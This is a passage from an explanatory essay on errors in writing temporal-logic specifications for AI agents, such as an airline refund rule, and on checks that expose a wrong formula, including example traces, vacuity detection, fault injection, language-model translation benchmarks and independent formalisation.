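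Experts also publish such errors. Any trace that starts with the red light off satisfies the formula (G red) U (¬red), because "until" is true immediately if its second formula is, but Greenman and colleagues call the formula unsatisfiable. Similarly, F x means the same as (¬x) U x, because if x is ever true, there is a first time, and x is false at every position before it. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless gives belief in this equivalence as an example of learners expecting too much of a formula.

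Researchers built a tutor that gives people multiple-choice questions on linear temporal logic (LTL). By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong. More than a quarter of the wrong answers came from assuming a G ("always") operator that wasn't there.

People also make mistakes when they write formulas about finite traces. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, reports a test in which participants in a 2023 research symposium on these logics got 34% of their formulas wrong. Two groups of students who had just had lectures and homework on the subject got 21% and 25% wrong. The symposium participants answered only a random selection of the questions and initially had 15 minutes, so the comparison doesn't show that they knew less than the students.

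Meaningful names may add to the problem. According to Siu and colleagues, computer scientists trained in Z fell back on everyday reasoning in earlier experiments when a specification referred to real-world things. A reader who sees words like "refund" and "lookup" may assume the sensible order from experience instead of working it out from the formula.

### Translating English with language models

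Companies may prefer to have a language model translate their policies into formal specifications. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck in making agents safe, citing results from one benchmark, Planetarium.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models can translate English descriptions of tasks, such as gathering all the balls in one room, into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. A PDDL description lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal, and a separate program, the planner, works out the steps. The benchmark checks first whether a parser accepts the model's PDDL, then whether a planner can solve the problem it describes, and finally whether it means the same as a correct version.

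The comparison has to allow for the many ways of writing the same problem. The program turns each version into a graph of objects and facts, and adds any facts that the goal implies but doesn't list. It then tries to match the objects so that the two graphs are identical. If it succeeds, the versions describe the same problem, even if they use different names.

| Stage | Share of GPT-4o's output that passed |
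|---|---|
| The parser accepts it | 96.1% |
| A planner can solve it | 94.4% |
| It describes the right problem | 24.8% |

So in about 70% of cases, a planner would have returned a plan that solved a different problem. The best model, Gemma 2 27B, was right 34.2% of the time. It is a smaller open-weight model that the researchers had trained further on examples from the benchmark.

These figures probably understate how well the models captured the meaning of the English. The models often declared object types, which two of the benchmark's three domains don't use, and accuracy rose a great deal when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake. But the models may have been copying versions of the same puzzles from their training data. The test was also narrow, since the researchers generated the descriptions from templates for three simple domains.

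The results, including the range of 24.8% to 34.2% quoted in a 2026 review, also describe what models could do in 2024. Much more capable models have since replaced GPT-4o. The benchmark still gives good reason for human experts to review every statement, as they did in the Signal project, because a parser and a planner both accepted most of the wrong output.

Some target languages are designed to leave less room for error. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), which uses feedback to translate English into signal temporal logic, attaches an explicit time interval to every temporal operator. The wrong rule then contains F with the interval [0, ∞), counted from the refund, and a careful reader might notice that the interval does not cover an earlier lookup. But if the translator fills in [0, ∞) whenever the English gives no time, many correct rules would have the same interval, and readers may stop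 checking it.

Elkoussy and Perez avoid translation by having people write rules directly in terms of the agent's tools, so it is clear which call a word like "search" refers to. People can still get the order wrong. One of the paper's examples is G (search → F cite), which is correct because a citation should come after the search. Someone who copies the pattern for "refund" and "lookup" gets G (refund → F lookup), the wrong version of rule 1, because it puts the lookup after the refund.

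### Checks that can expose a wrong formula

Engineers use several checks to find out whether a formula matches the intended meaning. The wrong version of rule 1 shows what each check can find or miss.

#### Example sessions

An engineer can show the airline's staff a few sessions, ask which are acceptable, and compare their answers with the formula's results. Either trace A or trace D is enough to show that the formula states the wrong rule. Traces B and C don't reveal the error, so an author who tests only one obvious violation and one harmless session will miss it.

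Judging one session is probably easier than judging a whole specification. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers from *Little Tricky Logic* and found that its participants had matched single traces to formulas more accurately than their own participants had judged specifications. Part of the difference is that the *Little Tricky Logic* participants had more training and only two answers to choose from. The airline's staff would have an easier task than either group, because they only have to know what they want and never see a formula.

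A program can choose the sessions. The one in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) starts with all the formulas up to a given size that fit the answers so far. It picks two, searches for a trace that satisfies one but not the other, and asks the user whether that trace is acceptable. Either answer rules out at least one formula. For rule 1 and the wrong rule, the shortest such traces have two calls, either lookup followed by refund or refund followed by lookup.

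Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 target formulas, with up to 5.1 million candidates. When it compared all the remaining candidates, it identified every target, and after ten initial traces it needed fewer than seven more questions on average. However, another program answered in place of the user and never made a mistake. The researchers also set the size limit just above the target's size, which nobody would know in practice. If the intended rule is larger than the limit, the search may never consider it.

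The program can also ask only about sessions that can happen, so users don't have to judge absurd ones. But suppose the airline's software looks up the record at the start of every session and again after every payment. The agent then satisfies both formulas in every possible session, so no question can show which formula the user meant. This does no harm until a developer removes the first lookup to save time, relying on the rule to catch any problem.

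#### Surprising consequences

An engineer can also check a formula by deriving its consequences. The wrong rule entails that no session ends with a refund. A solver can confirm this by searching for a session that satisfies the rule and ends with a refund, and finding none. If the airline's normal sessions end with a refund, this result would suggest that the rule does not say what the airline meant.

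Other consequences are falsely reassuring. Both the wrong rule and rule 1 entail that every session with a refund also contains a lookup, so an engineer who checks that consequence gets the answer she hoped for even if she wrote the wrong rule. People who tend to confirm a specification, as in the capture-the-flag experiment, may well think of such consequences first.

#### Rules that hold vacuously

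Running a model checker may expose the wrong rule. For the five-state refund agent without the shortcut, the checker returns trace A as a counterexample, and the engineer can see that nothing is wrong with trace A. But if she trusts the formula more than the session, she may "repair" the agent by adding a lookup after the refund, so that it produces trace E and passes the check.

An agent can also pass a rule vacuously. If someone has switched off the refund tool in the test environment, no refund ever happens, and the wrong rule holds for that reason alone. Vacuity detectors replace part of a formula and check whether the verdict changes. Here the detector would replace "F lookup" with a statement that is always false. If the agent still passes, the lookup did not affect the result, and the engineer should find out why.

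This check would miss the error in the repaired agent. That agent does pay refunds, so the altered rule fails while the original holds. The tool therefore reports a genuine pass, even though the rule the agent satisfies is wrong.

#### Breaking the agent on purpose

An engineer can also insert a fault in the agent, instead of changing the formula, and see whether the rule detects it. Removing the first lookup from the repaired agent turns trace E into trace D. The wrong rule still holds on trace D, although rule 1 should catch this fault, so the engineer knows that the wrong rule is too weak.

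The test's result depends on which fault she introduces. If she removes both lookups, the agent produces trace B and the wrong rule fails as it should, so the test seems to confirm the rule. A rule may also hold after a change because the change was harmless, so someone has to check each case.

Prasad and colleagues change formulas to reflect mistakes that learners make, such as dropping a G, and show a trace that separates the two versions. This works well in their tutor, which has the correct answer. But an author who used it to test the wrong rule could become more convinced that the rule is right. Trace B is unacceptable, and the wrong rule rejects it while the version without a G accepts it, so the author would conclude that the wrong rule is the better formula.

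#### Clarifying questions

Some tools ask the user to clarify what a sentence means, or show how they translated it. NL2Spec, for example, shows each English phrase next to the part of the formula translated from it, and lets the user correct the pairs. A user who sees "only after looking it up" next to "F lookup" has a fair chance of noticing the mismatch if she knows that F means "eventually".

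Roy and Huang use questions that a user can answer without knowing formal logic. One is whether any events happen in the wrong order. If the user says yes, the program prompts the user for those events and their correct order. For trace D, the airline would answer that the lookup has to come before the refund. A person or program then has to translate that answer into a formula, which is a smaller version of the original translation problem. Roy and Huang assume in their experiments that this step succeeds.

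Even a truthful answer can point to the wrong formula. The program links the answer about order to a list of common patterns, which includes the pattern of the wrong rule and the strong until, but not the weak until that rule 1 needs. If the program uses the answer only to decide which candidates to compare first, it will at most ask some extra questions. But if it uses the answer to exclude candidates, it may choose a formula from the list that fits all the labelled traces and still isn't rule 1. In the experiments, correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%.

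#### A second formalisation

Two engineers can formalise the same sentence independently, and a program can then search for a trace that one formula accepts and the other rejects. If one engineer writes the wrong rule and the other writes rule 1, the program might return "refund, lookup". The airline can then settle which engineer is right by judging whether that one short session should be allowed. Siu and colleagues suggest something similar, asking people to choose the valid specification from several, because it is too easy to approve a specification when it is the only option.

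If two researchers each made mistakes 28% of the time, independently, both would be wrong in about 8% of cases. Real mistakes are less independent. In *Little Tricky Logic*, leaving out a G was the most common error among both students and researchers when writing formulas, and two people who both leave it out will agree. Two copies of the same language model are even more likely to share a mistake.

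The engineers also start from the same English, so if they formalise the airline's four rules, neither version will require the agent to verify the customer before paying.
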